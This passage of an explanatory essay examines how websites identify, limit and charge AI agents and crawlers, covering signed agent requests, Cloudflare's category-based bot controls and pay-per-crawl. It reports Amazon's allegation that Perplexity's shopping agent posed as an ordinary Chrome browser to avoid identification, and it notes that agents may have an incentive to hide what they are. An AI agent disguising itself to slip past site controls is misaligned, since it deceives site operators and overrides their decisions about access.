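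1. The agent signs each request with a private key and includes the web address where it publishes the matching public key.
2. The server fetches the public key and checks the signature.
3. The server can then recognise later requests from the same address, and limit or block them.

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. *web-bot-auth*, a blog's guide to the proposal, lists an Amazon engineer as a co-author of a related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026). That draft would let agents publish their purpose and expected request rate.

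A valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether the agent is harmless. An operator whose address gets blocked can set up a new one, and Meunier and Major say their system is meant for honest clients. Switching addresses would hurt an operator only if sites gave better service to agents they already knew. Signing is a cooperative solution for now, but it would become a market solution if sites did this.

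At present, however, agents can have an incentive to hide what they are. Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through automatically. Now, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026), access depends on the bot's category. An agent that identifies itself honestly may therefore be blocked for being an agent.

Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity avoided identification by disguising Comet's agent as a normal Chrome browser. Perplexity's spokesman defended "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want" in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. This doesn't answer the charge of disguise, because users could have that right even if the agent had to identify itself.

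### Charging for pages

Cloudflare has also tried charging crawlers. In its pay-per-crawl system, a crawler's request includes the price its operator is willing to pay. If the request passes the system's checks, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the operator, and pays the publisher. Otherwise, it returns the code 402, "payment required".

Some publishers want this because a complete block also shuts out possible customers. Their market is growing. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. TinyFish's blog post *when enforcement becomes a product* objects that both sides need Cloudflare accounts, which gives one firm great influence over who may read the web. It adds that the system was still in private testing in late 2025, with no public figures on its use.

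Paid crawling meets Nagle's definition of a market only if the price makes restraint the best choice for the crawler's owner. A publisher will probably base the price on what its articles are worth. To control load, though, the price would have to rise when the server was busy, as link prices do in Low and Lapsley's algorithm, and be higher for pages that take the server more work to generate. The system also depends on identifying crawlers, because one that passes for a person's browser pays nothing.
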